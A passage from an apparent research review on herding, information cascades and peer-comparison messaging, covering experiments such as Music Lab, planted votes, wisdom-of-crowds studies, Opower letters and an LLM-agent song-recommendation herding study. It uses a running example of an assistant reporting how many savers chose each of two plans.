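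More options don't always help, though. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) describes people choosing among points on a line, only one of which earns a reward. Some people have no signal, and others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise. Herds still form on wrong points because a near miss earns nothing, so people gain nothing by moving their choice slightly towards their own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a new option can make things worse, for instance if it is an attractive compromise that people settle on before they have used what they know.

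Smith and Sørensen (2000) kept the two options and varied the strength of the private signals instead. They found that people eventually learn which option is better if and only if signals are unbounded, meaning that for any level of certainty short of 100%, somebody may receive evidence that strong. Then, however large the majority for plan A, someone such as an actuary who has worked through the charges might know enough to choose plan B, and everyone who sees this can infer that the person had a strong reason. But few people have evidence that strong, so learning is much slower than it would be if people shared their evidence directly.

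If there is a limit to how strong any one person's signal can be, people never learn more from each other's choices than they would from two signals of that maximum strength. Suppose the best-informed saver would be 90% sure, or odds of 9 to 1. No number of observed choices could then justify odds above 81 to 1. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25 to 1.

### What people do in the laboratory

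Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the classic test of the theory. In each sequence, six people took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from one of two urns and then announcing which urn they thought it was. The ball indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, a later paper by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 sequences, and that at least one cascade formed and broke in 27%. People whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, although the theory predicts that nobody would.

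Sequences of six are too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with signals that were right five or six times in nine. Participants earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. The theory predicts that nearly every sequence will settle into one lasting cascade, but only 25 of the 322 did. In the others, cascades kept breaking and re-forming, on average 7.5 times per sequence in the 40-person sequences with the weaker signals.

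The breaks were informative, since 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a signal against it. After a cascade on the wrong urn broke, the next one was on the right urn in more than 21% of cases, while a correct cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one in less than 6%. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, mostly ones that cost them little money, and everyone takes these mistakes into account. Every choice then carries a little information, and beliefs eventually converge on the truth. Forty people were often too few for that, because most wrong cascades that broke re-formed on the same urn.

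Participants also followed their own signal about 85% of the time when the evidence was exactly balanced. With signals that are right 60% of the time, that habit alone would raise the chance that the first cascade is correct from 63% to 67%.

Cascades probably break so often partly because people trust their own evidence too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and looked at situations in which participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal. Participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs in those situations, only slightly more than they would have by guessing.

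*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker did, in a nearly identical collection of 30,683 decisions. It used the true accuracies of the signals, which the participants had known, whereas Weizsäcker had estimated them from the data. The table compares the two analyses.

| When following others was the better choice | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
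|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions in which participants followed others | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being right at which half of them followed others | 68% | 61% |

A perfect reasoner would follow others as soon as the chance of being right by doing so passed 50%. When following their own signal was the better choice, participants did so 92% of the time. By this corrected measure, the bias did not cost participants much. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention that the bias nearly disappeared in a later experiment they ran, which had almost 20,000 observations.

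In the savings example, the third saver with a contrary signal should be 53% confident in plan A. That is well below 61%, so many real savers would presumably stick with their own signal, and the cascade would not start there. Doing so makes them slightly less likely to choose the better plan, but it helps everyone who comes later because their choices reveal their evidence. A majority among such people is therefore stronger evidence than the cascade model implies.

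Copying can also help people who find information hard to use. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) gave participants a public data set and showed some of them what others had done. The others' actions contained no additional information about which choice would pay, yet the people who saw them chose the best action more often. A user who cannot make sense of a table of charges might benefit from seeing the choices of people who can.

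How well a group pools its information also depends on who can see whose guesses. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had participants guess repeatedly after seeing a private signal and their neighbours' earlier guesses. In some networks, participants could not have pooled their information even if everyone had behaved optimally. Participants also underreacted to new information and did not imitate better-informed neighbours enough.

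These results apply only partly to assistants. Anderson and Holt's participants all had a signal, knew how accurate it was, and saw the earlier choices in order. A user who hears "700 of 1,000" doesn't know whether the other savers had any evidence, how accurate it was, or in what order they chose. Many of them may have had no private signal to overweight and copied others.

### Herding among language-model agents

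Language models also follow counts. In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues had 168,480 agents, running on thirteen older models, recommend songs (*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*). Each agent received a short description of a person, including age, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

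For each model, one group of 1,440 agents did not see other agents' choices. Sixteen other groups of 720 agents saw how often earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first. All groups used the same songs and started with no recommendations, so large differences between them would show that early choices had influenced later ones.

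The counts changed the recommendations of all thirteen models. Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the songs' shares of recommendations among agents who saw counts with their shares among agents who didn't. They calculated the same measure for Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people downloaded songs with or without seeing download counts. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when titles were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first.

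Early choices had a lasting effect. For all thirteen models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of 15 of the 16 groups. The models did not consistently correct in this way, and when popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero.

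GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was more than eight times as high. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, so newer models may do better, but even the less susceptible ones did not reliably correct themselves. Herding weakened but did not disappear when agents could read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four, so part of the effect came from agents never looking at unpopular songs.

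The experiment shows little about how human users would respond to an assistant. Its human figures come from Music Lab, where people listened to different songs and decided whether to download them, and Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people would allow a direct comparison. People in Music Lab also favoured songs near the top of the list more than the models did, so some of the human herding was probably a response to position. Because songs have no correct answer, the study shows that counts changed which songs the agents recommended, but not that they made the agents less accurate.

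It is more relevant to assistants that silently use such counts, and to agents that choose on users' behalf. A thousand plan purchases by agents running on the same model might provide little more evidence than one judgement, because r would be close to 1.

### When other users have different needs

So far we have assumed that one plan is better for everyone, as Bikhchandani and colleagues do in their 1992 model by giving every chooser the same costs and gains. But savers differ, so a majority can choose a plan that is right for its members and wrong for the user who hears about it.

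Suppose plan A is better for savers who will need their money within five years, and plan B is better for those who can wait. Each saver decides alone and picks the right plan for their situation 90% of the time. If 750 of the 1,000 savers need early access, the choices are as follows.

| Savers | Took plan A | Took plan B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the money within five years | 675 | 75 | 750 |
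| Can wait | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| All | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A user who can wait and is told only the bottom row will lean towards plan A, although 90% of savers in the same position took plan B. Nobody copied anyone in this example, and most people chose well, but the bottom row also counts savers whose position differed from this user's.

The assistant would do better to count only the 250 savers who can wait. If judgements are correlated, using the smaller sample loses very little evidence. With r = 0.1, 250 people provide as much evidence as 9.7 independent judgements, and 1,000 provide as much as 9.9. Finding out which earlier users could wait is a harder problem, because the count will miss those who never mentioned it.

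The full count is useful to users who don't know whether they will need the money early, because it shows how common that need is. If the assistant knows that people choose correctly for themselves 90% of the time, it can infer from the 700 who chose plan A that 75% of savers need early access. A user who knows nothing else about their own future should give plan A a 75% chance of being right for them. Counting a million savers instead of a thousand would not raise this chance, since a quarter of savers would still be better off with plan B.

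Facts about the user can easily change this 75%. Suppose the user has a secure job and a separate emergency fund, and this combination is four times as common among savers who can wait as among those who cannot. The odds in favour of plan A fall from 3:1 to 3:4, and its probability from 75% to 43%. If one plan had been better for everyone and all 1,000 savers had judged independently, the odds would have been 10⁷⁰:1, and a fact of this strength would have made no practical difference.

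A split of 700 to 300 fits the table above, but it would fit equally well if savers shared the same needs and chose correctly 70% of the time, or if 400 people copied each other and the other 600 divided evenly. More data of the same kind may not show which explanation is right. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen found that when people have different preferences, learning can stall in a state they call confounded learning. Choices then keep dividing between the options indefinitely, and nobody can tell from them which option suits whom.

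Even an accurate probability is not enough to choose a plan, because one mistake may cost more than the other. The user with the emergency fund has a 57% chance of being able to wait. Suppose plan B would earn that user £300 more than plan A over five years, but leave them £600 worse off than plan A if they withdrew early. Plan B would then lose about £86 on average compared with plan A. It would be the better choice only if the chance of being able to wait were above two-thirds.

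## Experiments on ratings, rankings and group estimates

Suppose an assistant shows every saver how many others have chosen each of two plans, and after a year 700 of 1,000 savers have chosen plan A. Nobody can tell how many would have chosen it without the count, because every saver saw it. To measure the count's effect, researchers need to repeat the process with several separate groups of savers or change the displayed count at random.

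### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands and drew 14,341 people over two successive experiments, mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

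A fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experiment randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero, so if the songs' popularity differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, the counts must have caused the extra difference.

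The first experiment listed the songs in random order, and the second listed the most downloaded songs first. The figures below are from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor listened to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
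| Chance that a visitor listened to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The last row gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Among visitors to the second experiment who saw no counts, it was only 0.19. Showing counts therefore made the popular songs more popular, and listing those songs first increased the effect.

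Counts also made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds with counts than between two halves of the independent group. The difference between worlds was about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs that did best among independent visitors rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A newcomer could use one world's chart to avoid the worst songs, but not to reliably pick the best of the rest.

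The visitors may still have benefited from seeing download counts. Salganik and Watts describe a paradox in which a count gives each person useful information, but if people use it, the next count contains less information. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, people who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they listened to, compared with 14% for people who didn't, and gave slightly higher ratings (2.70 stars against 2.55). This fits the claim that counts are useful to individuals, since the people who saw them seem to have wasted less time on songs they disliked, although the counts may also have made them like the songs more.

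Participants in the third experiment who saw counts listened to 7.2 songs each, about twice as many as in the second experiment. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the outcomes seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were more likely to be noticed because people tried more songs.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall, and popularity became a worse guide to appeal. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a recovery like the self-correcting cascades that Goeree and colleagues observed, in which people who resist the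 majority give others a reason to resist it too. People who choose before such a recovery is complete can still be misled.

Like the experiment with song-recommending agents, Music Lab cannot show that anyone chose wrongly. The stakes were also low, and the typical visitor listened to just one song. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews.

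### A single random vote

Download counts in the original Music Lab worlds recorded real choices. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested what happens when the first piece of popularity information is random. Over five months, they randomly gave comments on a news site an up vote, a down vote or no vote. Because the assignment was random, the three groups of comments were equally good on average, and any later difference in their scores was a distortion caused by the added votes.

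MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes an experiment on 101,281 comments. When researchers planted an up-vote on a comment, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to vote it up. Comments with a planted up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

Planted down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who apparently wanted to correct an unfair score, and the two cancelled out. Taylor (2013) adds in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the planted votes led more people to vote, but that there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. At least part of the effect therefore came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

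Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if people on this site tended to vote up. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit, with a different result. The researchers planted votes on some of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, left the rest alone as controls, and checked the scores four days later. The table shows the change in average final score.

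| | After one up-vote | After one down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| News site, comments | +25% | no lasting change |
| Reddit, posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit, comments | no clear effect | −37% |

The difference probably has to do with which comments readers could still see. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, whereas the news site ordered them by time. A comment that drops out of sight on Reddit has little chance of getting votes that would correct its score. The Reddit averages are less certain than they look because a few posts and comments with enormous scores dominate them.

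Glenski and Weninger also describe an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg changed the order of social media posts. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of dull material, while ranking by popularity amplified small early differences and made the results very inconsistent. People may not notice these influences. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

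A user choosing between two savings plans can see both, so the news site is the closer comparison. If savers behaved like the site's readers, undeserved bad ratings would tend to fade and undeserved good ones would tend to last, so a bank could benefit from planting a few favourable ratings early on. It is less clear whether savers would herd at all. On the news site, people herded on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Savings could count as business or as economics, and nobody has explained why the two differ.

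### Estimates that converge

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether a group gets closer to it. The average of many people's independent estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual ones, an effect called the wisdom of crowds. This happens when people err in different directions and their errors cancel out.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing.

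Students who saw others' estimates moved towards each other, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also tended to lie further from the middle of the group's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by pairing the lowest estimate with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, then counting the pairs that enclosed the true value. The highest possible score for 12 people is six, and seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one. Students nevertheless became more confident than those who had answered alone.

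An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to show who gains and who loses from this:

average individual error = collective error + variety.

Individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and variety is the average squared distance between the estimates and the group's average.

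Suppose plan B would charge £100 for a withdrawal in year three, and three savers estimate the charge at £60, £90 and £180. Their average is £110, so the collective error is 10² = 100. Variety is 2,600 and the average individual error is 2,700. After seeing each other's figures, they revise their estimates to £105, £110 and £115. The average and the collective error stay the same, but variety falls to about 17 and the average individual error to about 117.

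All but one of these savers are now closer to the truth, and the exception has moved from £10 below it to £10 above. But somebody who consults all three is worse off, because the true figure used to lie within the range of their estimates, £60 to £180, and now lies outside a range so narrow that they appear to agree. The identity implies that individual error falls if variety falls sharply and collective error does not rise. So in Zurich, too, seeing others' estimates must have made the typical student more accurate, while making the group less useful to an outsider.

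### Why another experiment found improvement

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's average could improve too. They recruited people online and paid them for accurate estimates of things like the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave one answer alone and then had two chances to revise it.

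Thirteen groups of 40 people formed decentralized networks, in which everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. Another 13 formed star networks, in which one central person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives errors as multiples of the standard deviation of people's first answers.

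| | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's average, decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Error of the group's average, control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average individual error, decentralized | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Average individual error, control | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average estimate became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralized groups. Variety also fell, with the standard deviation dropping from 0.96 to 0.55, so a loss of variety does not necessarily make a group less accurate.

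The improvement depends on who changes their mind. If the savers who guessed £60, £90 and £180 all moved halfway to the average of £110, the average would stay the same. If only the saver who guessed £180 did so, it would fall to £98, closer to the true £100. Becker and colleagues found that, among people equally far from their neighbours' average, those further from the truth tended to revise their answers more (a correlation of 0.25).

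In the star networks, the result depended on the person in the centre. When that person's view moved the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it moved the group away from the truth, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Becker and colleagues would have struggled to pick a reliable centre in advance, because people who did well on one question were barely more likely than others to do well on the next.

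Network shape doesn't explain the disagreement with Lorenz and colleagues. The Zurich students all saw the same information about one another, so no one had a privileged position there either. The two results are fairly close. Collective error in Zurich fell slightly, especially among students who saw the group's average, as Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote. They also measured error on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to huge overestimates, whereas Becker and colleagues used ordinary averages.

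The choice of scale matters because many of the first guesses in Zurich were wildly high.

| Question | True value | Ordinary average of first estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

Most students guessed too low, and a few guessed so high that they pulled the ordinary average far above the truth. The students who saw that average then raised their estimates, which happened to move the typical answer toward the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warn that the result could differ for other questions.

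### How wrong the first answers are

A modelling study, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general, because the effect depends on how accurate and varied people's initial estimates are. Ten years later, researchers still often emphasized the structure of the network. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd.

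Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to combine the two views. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence, and the group's final estimate is

ω × that person's first estimate + (1 − ω) × the average of all first estimates,

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides everything.

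Suppose five savers estimate plan B's £100 charge at £80, £90, £110, £120 and £2,000. Their average is £480. If ω is one third and the influential person is the one who said £110, the group's estimate falls to £357. It would improve by about as much if the influential person were any of the other three who guessed close to £100. If each saver is equally likely to be influential, there is therefore an 80% chance that unequal influence helps. If the influential person is the one who said £2,000, the estimate rises to £987.

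Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups with more centralized influence ended up more accurate when a few very high guesses stretched out the first estimates, while decentralized groups did better when the estimates were spread more evenly. However, they assumed that any exchange of estimates makes influence less equal than when people answer alone, and they covered only numerical questions whose answers cannot be negative.

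These results only weakly support letting one person dominate. In the example, the average error over the five possible cases is £380, the same as when everyone counted equally. Unequal influence usually helps a little and occasionally does a lot of harm. An assistant that collects the estimates can do better by reporting the median, which is £110 here and is hardly affected by one absurd guess.

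Taking the median doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. In Zurich, the median was too low on all six questions, though only slightly on one. If most savers overlook one of plan B's charges, the median estimate will be too low, and showing it will make the few who noticed the charge doubt themselves. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* therefore advises caution about relying on repeatedly shared opinions for important group decisions.

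### When a count would help savers

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two financial products. They do suggest what to look at before showing savers a count.

The number of options matters because a count of earlier choices directs attention as well as providing evidence. A saver choosing between two plans can read about both. If there were 48 savings accounts and the assistant described the most popular ones first, this would be much more like the second Music Lab experiment, and a good account that few people chose early on might never be properly considered. Naming plan A first and adding that 700 people chose it also directs attention to the popular option, but only slightly.

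The effect of showing the count also depends on which savers it would persuade. The count would help if savers who have misread the charges are unsure and follow the majority, while those who have worked them out keep their view. But it would hurt if a misleading advert has made the mistaken savers confident and left the careful ones in doubt. A randomised trial that records how many savers switch in each direction would show whether the count helps or hurts.

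The type of question also matters. Someone revising an estimate can move part of the way and still reveal some private evidence, as can a saver who is able to split money between the plans. The improvement that Becker and colleagues found therefore supports showing what earlier savers thought the charge would be more than it supports showing how many took plan A. If savers are estimating their own chance of needing the money early, an ordinary average is fairly safe, because nobody can answer more than 100%. The median is safer for estimates in pounds, which have no upper limit.

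The assistant is at the centre of a star network, since users all talk to it but not to each other. If it passes on an accurate summary of what users thought before they asked, each user learns from all the others, much as the Zurich students did when they saw the group's average. If it passes on its own opinion, it acts like the central person in the star networks, and the group becomes more or less accurate depending on which way that opinion errs. A count of the plans users chose after the assistant recommended plan A would look like a summary of users' own views but would partly reflect the assistant's opinion.

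## How people respond when told what their peers do

Most experiments on ratings and estimates measure what happens to a group. But when an assistant tells one saver that 700 of 1,000 others took plan A, it may first change that saver's own decision. Researchers have tested similar messages, called descriptive-norm messages, on diners, hotel guests, households and employees.

### Diners and the most popular dishes

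*Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2007) describes an experiment at a Beijing restaurant chain with about 60 hot dishes on its menu. In five restaurants, randomly chosen tables had a plaque listing that restaurant's five bestselling dishes from the previous week. The other tables had no plaque. Diners might order a listed dish only because the plaque brought it to mind, so in four other restaurants the plaques listed five "sample dishes" in random order. These always included the three bestsellers, but the plaques didn't identify them as popular.

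Diners at tables without a plaque ordered the average top-five dish 16.2% of the time. A plaque ranking the top five dishes raised this by 2.1 percentage points, or about 13%. A second estimate put the increase at 3 points, or almost 18%, after using the previous week's sales to correct for differences between tables. The published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), gives a range of 13 to 20%. Listing a dish as a sample had no significant effect, so diners seem to have responded to the dishes' popularity.

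The change is smaller than these percentages make it sound. An increase of 2 to 3 points for each of the five dishes adds up to one extra bestseller ordered for every seven to ten tables, so most tables probably ordered what they would have ordered anyway.

Diners who saw the ranking also reported a better meal, while those who saw the sample dishes did not. The effect on orders was somewhat stronger among infrequent customers, though Cai and colleagues call this evidence modest. *The influence of food recommendations* (Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres, 2022) reports a similar pattern at a food festival, where "most popular" was the only recommendation that significantly raised demand, and only among visitors from outside the region. Both results fit informational influence, since people who know little about the food have the most to learn from others.

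People may also respond more to peers who resemble them. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) tested signs asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. Signs saying that most guests reused theirs worked better than the usual appeal to protect the environment, and they worked best when they described guests in the setting closest to the reader's own.

### Households and their neighbours' electricity use

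The largest trials of peer comparison concern electricity use. The company Opower sent letters comparing each household's use with that of 100 neighbours with similar-sized homes and the same type of heating. In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) used randomised trials covering 600,000 households and estimated that the average programme cut electricity use by 2.0%, the same effect as a short-run price increase of 11 to 20%.

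The comparison may not explain all of the savings. According to J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the letters also gave advice on saving energy. J-PAL reports that households whose letters stopped after two years still used about 2% less electricity than the control group, while those who kept receiving letters saved 50 to 60% more than that.

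An average like this can hide people who move in the wrong direction. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left messages on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each message gave the household's electricity use, the neighbourhood average and some tips. On a randomly chosen half of the messages, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more. The table shows the change in daily use over the following week, in kilowatt-hours. The last row averages the two groups, weighted by size.

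| Household's earlier use | Comparison only | Comparison and face |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Below average | +0.89 | +0.24 |
| All | −0.05 | −0.62 |

When people saw only the comparison, low users increased their use enough to cancel almost all of the savings among high users. Schultz and colleagues explain that people treat the average as a standard and dislike being above or below it. Adding a happy face signalled approval of below-average use, and low users who saw it did not significantly increase theirs.

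This result is less secure than it seems because every household received a comparison. Some homes were low users at first only because the family was away, and they would have used more the next week whatever the message said. The fair test compares low users who received the happy face with those who did not. The two groups' changes in electricity use differed by 0.65 kilowatt-hours, and the published test statistics imply that this gap could easily be chance. Over the next three weeks the gap was 0.88, which is just about statistically significant, but that analysis left out 41 households that had moved between the high and low groups. Allcott's much larger study found no such rise among low users.

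Savings advice could have the same problem whenever it reports an amount. If an assistant mentions that the average user puts £200 a month into plan A, someone who was about to put in £400 may conclude that £200 is enough. This risk is smaller when the assistant reports only how many users chose each plan, because that gives no average amount to move towards.

### Workers who saved less

The trial closest to the savings example had a more surprising result. *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) reports the trial, which took place at an American manufacturer with about 15,000 US employees. In 2008 the company wrote to workers who had never joined its retirement plan, offering to let them start saving 6% of their pay by ticking a box and posting the form. A random two-thirds of the letters also gave the share of colleagues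 of about the same age who were already enrolled, between 77% and 93%, and invited the worker to join them.

The effect depended on why people were not saving. The company enrolled its non-union workers automatically, so any who were outside the plan had chosen to leave it. Unionised workers had to sign up themselves, and many had probably never got round to it. Of these unionised workers, 9.9% enrolled after a letter without the peer figure and only 6.3% after a letter with it, although Beshears and colleagues had expected them to be the easiest to influence.

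The figure had no significant average effect on the workers who had opted out, or on two groups of existing savers who received a similar letter about raising their contributions. With four groups, one odd result could be chance, but the unionised workers also enrolled less often when the letter gave a higher figure, by 1.8 percentage points for each additional point. This estimate cannot hold over the whole range of figures, because going from 77% to 93% would lower enrolment by 28 points, and only 9.9% enrolled without any figure. The estimate also shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers used only the jumps in the figure between neighbouring age groups.

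Beshears and colleagues suggest that the peer information discouraged some workers. The drop in enrolment was concentrated among those who earned less than the company's median in their state, and hearing that almost all their colleagues were already saving may have reminded them how far behind they were. Another possible explanation is that workers who had thought nearly everyone was saving relaxed on learning that only 80% were. That doesn't fit if higher figures really did reduce enrolment, because under this explanation they should have increased it.

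Someone choosing between pension plans A and B has already decided to save, so telling them how many people chose each plan is less likely to discourage them. The risk is greater for a user who asks whether it is worth starting a pension at 45. "Nine in ten people your age already have one" is meant to encourage, but a user on a low income may find it discouraging.

### The typical effect is small

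Individual trials can mislead because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. This publication bias makes the average published effect too large, especially when many of the studies are small.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies of health behaviour, with 85,759 participants in total. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.1, meaning the messages shifted behaviour by a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of this size, about 54% of the people who received a message would be above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. The effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias. No type of message, delivery method or target group did significantly better than the rest.

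*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 91 field studies of environmental behaviour. It combined many models of publication bias and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. In the table, a positive number means people behaved in a more environmentally friendly way.

| Group of estimates | Number | Before correction | After correction | After a narrower correction |
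|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 144 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Comparison with other people | 32 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Towel reuse | 18 | 0.168 | 0.023 | 0.047 |

The zero in the first row depends heavily on how one interprets the small studies, which tend to report larger effects. The main correction treats this pattern as a sign of bias, although small studies might also test more intensive programmes. The narrower correction adjusts only for significant results being more likely to be published, and under it the data are inconclusive about whether the average effect is zero. For comparisons with other people, the evidence for no average effect is only moderate under either correction.

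These results do not contradict Allcott's 2%. If households everywhere varied as much as those in San Marcos, a 2% cut would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.04. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 40,000 observations to reliably detect an effect of 0.028, and few trials are that large. Effects this small can still matter to a company with a billion users.

Some messages can work even when the average effect is near zero. In the data of Papakonstantinou and colleagues, letters comparing health professionals' prescribing with that of their peers had an effect of 0.34 in a trial with about 5,000 participants, while a message about health screening sent to a similar number of patients had an effect of −0.02. An average can also be zero because people moved in opposite directions, as the San Marcos households did. Few of the 89 studies checked whether the message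 had changed what people believed about others, so it is often unclear whether the messages told people anything new.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs about others

The strongest case for telling people what their peers believe is that they may already be acting on a false impression of it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives took a job. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen group the true figure. These men were more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

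A man who expects his neighbours to disapprove has a reason to hold back. The correction removed that reason by giving the true figure, so it worked even if the other men knew nothing about the labour market. The figure was also good evidence of the men's opinions because they had given them privately. A count of how many wives already had jobs would have been misleading, since it would have reflected the same fear of disapproval.

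An assistant could be useful in similar situations. Suppose a father wants to take six months of parental leave but assumes that his colleagues would resent it. If a good survey shows that most of them would approve, the assistant should probably tell him. People also underestimate how many others would pay to limit climate change, as Powdthavee and Geiger describe. A saver gains much less from learning how many people approve of plan A, because neither savings plan carries any stigma.

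Correcting people's beliefs about their peers can also change their behaviour for the worse. Many American colleges tell students how much their peers drink, because most students overestimate it. But Schultz and colleagues cite estimates that between a fifth and almost half of students underestimate it, so these students learn that others drink more than they thought. Schultz and colleagues also mention studies in which such campaigns increased the behaviour they were meant to reduce.

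An assistant has an advantage over a poster because it can first ask what the user believes. A father who already thinks his colleagues would approve does not need the survey. It is still unclear how much people's existing beliefs matter for norm messages in general. Flecke, a researcher on the health review, told the University of Innsbruck that future studies should examine whether the successful messages worked because people had misjudged the norm.

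### When the advice comes from an AI

People may respond differently when the information comes from a machine. Deutsch and Gerard thought that advice from a computer could hardly put social pressure on anyone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested a related question by giving people advice from one, three or five AIs at once.

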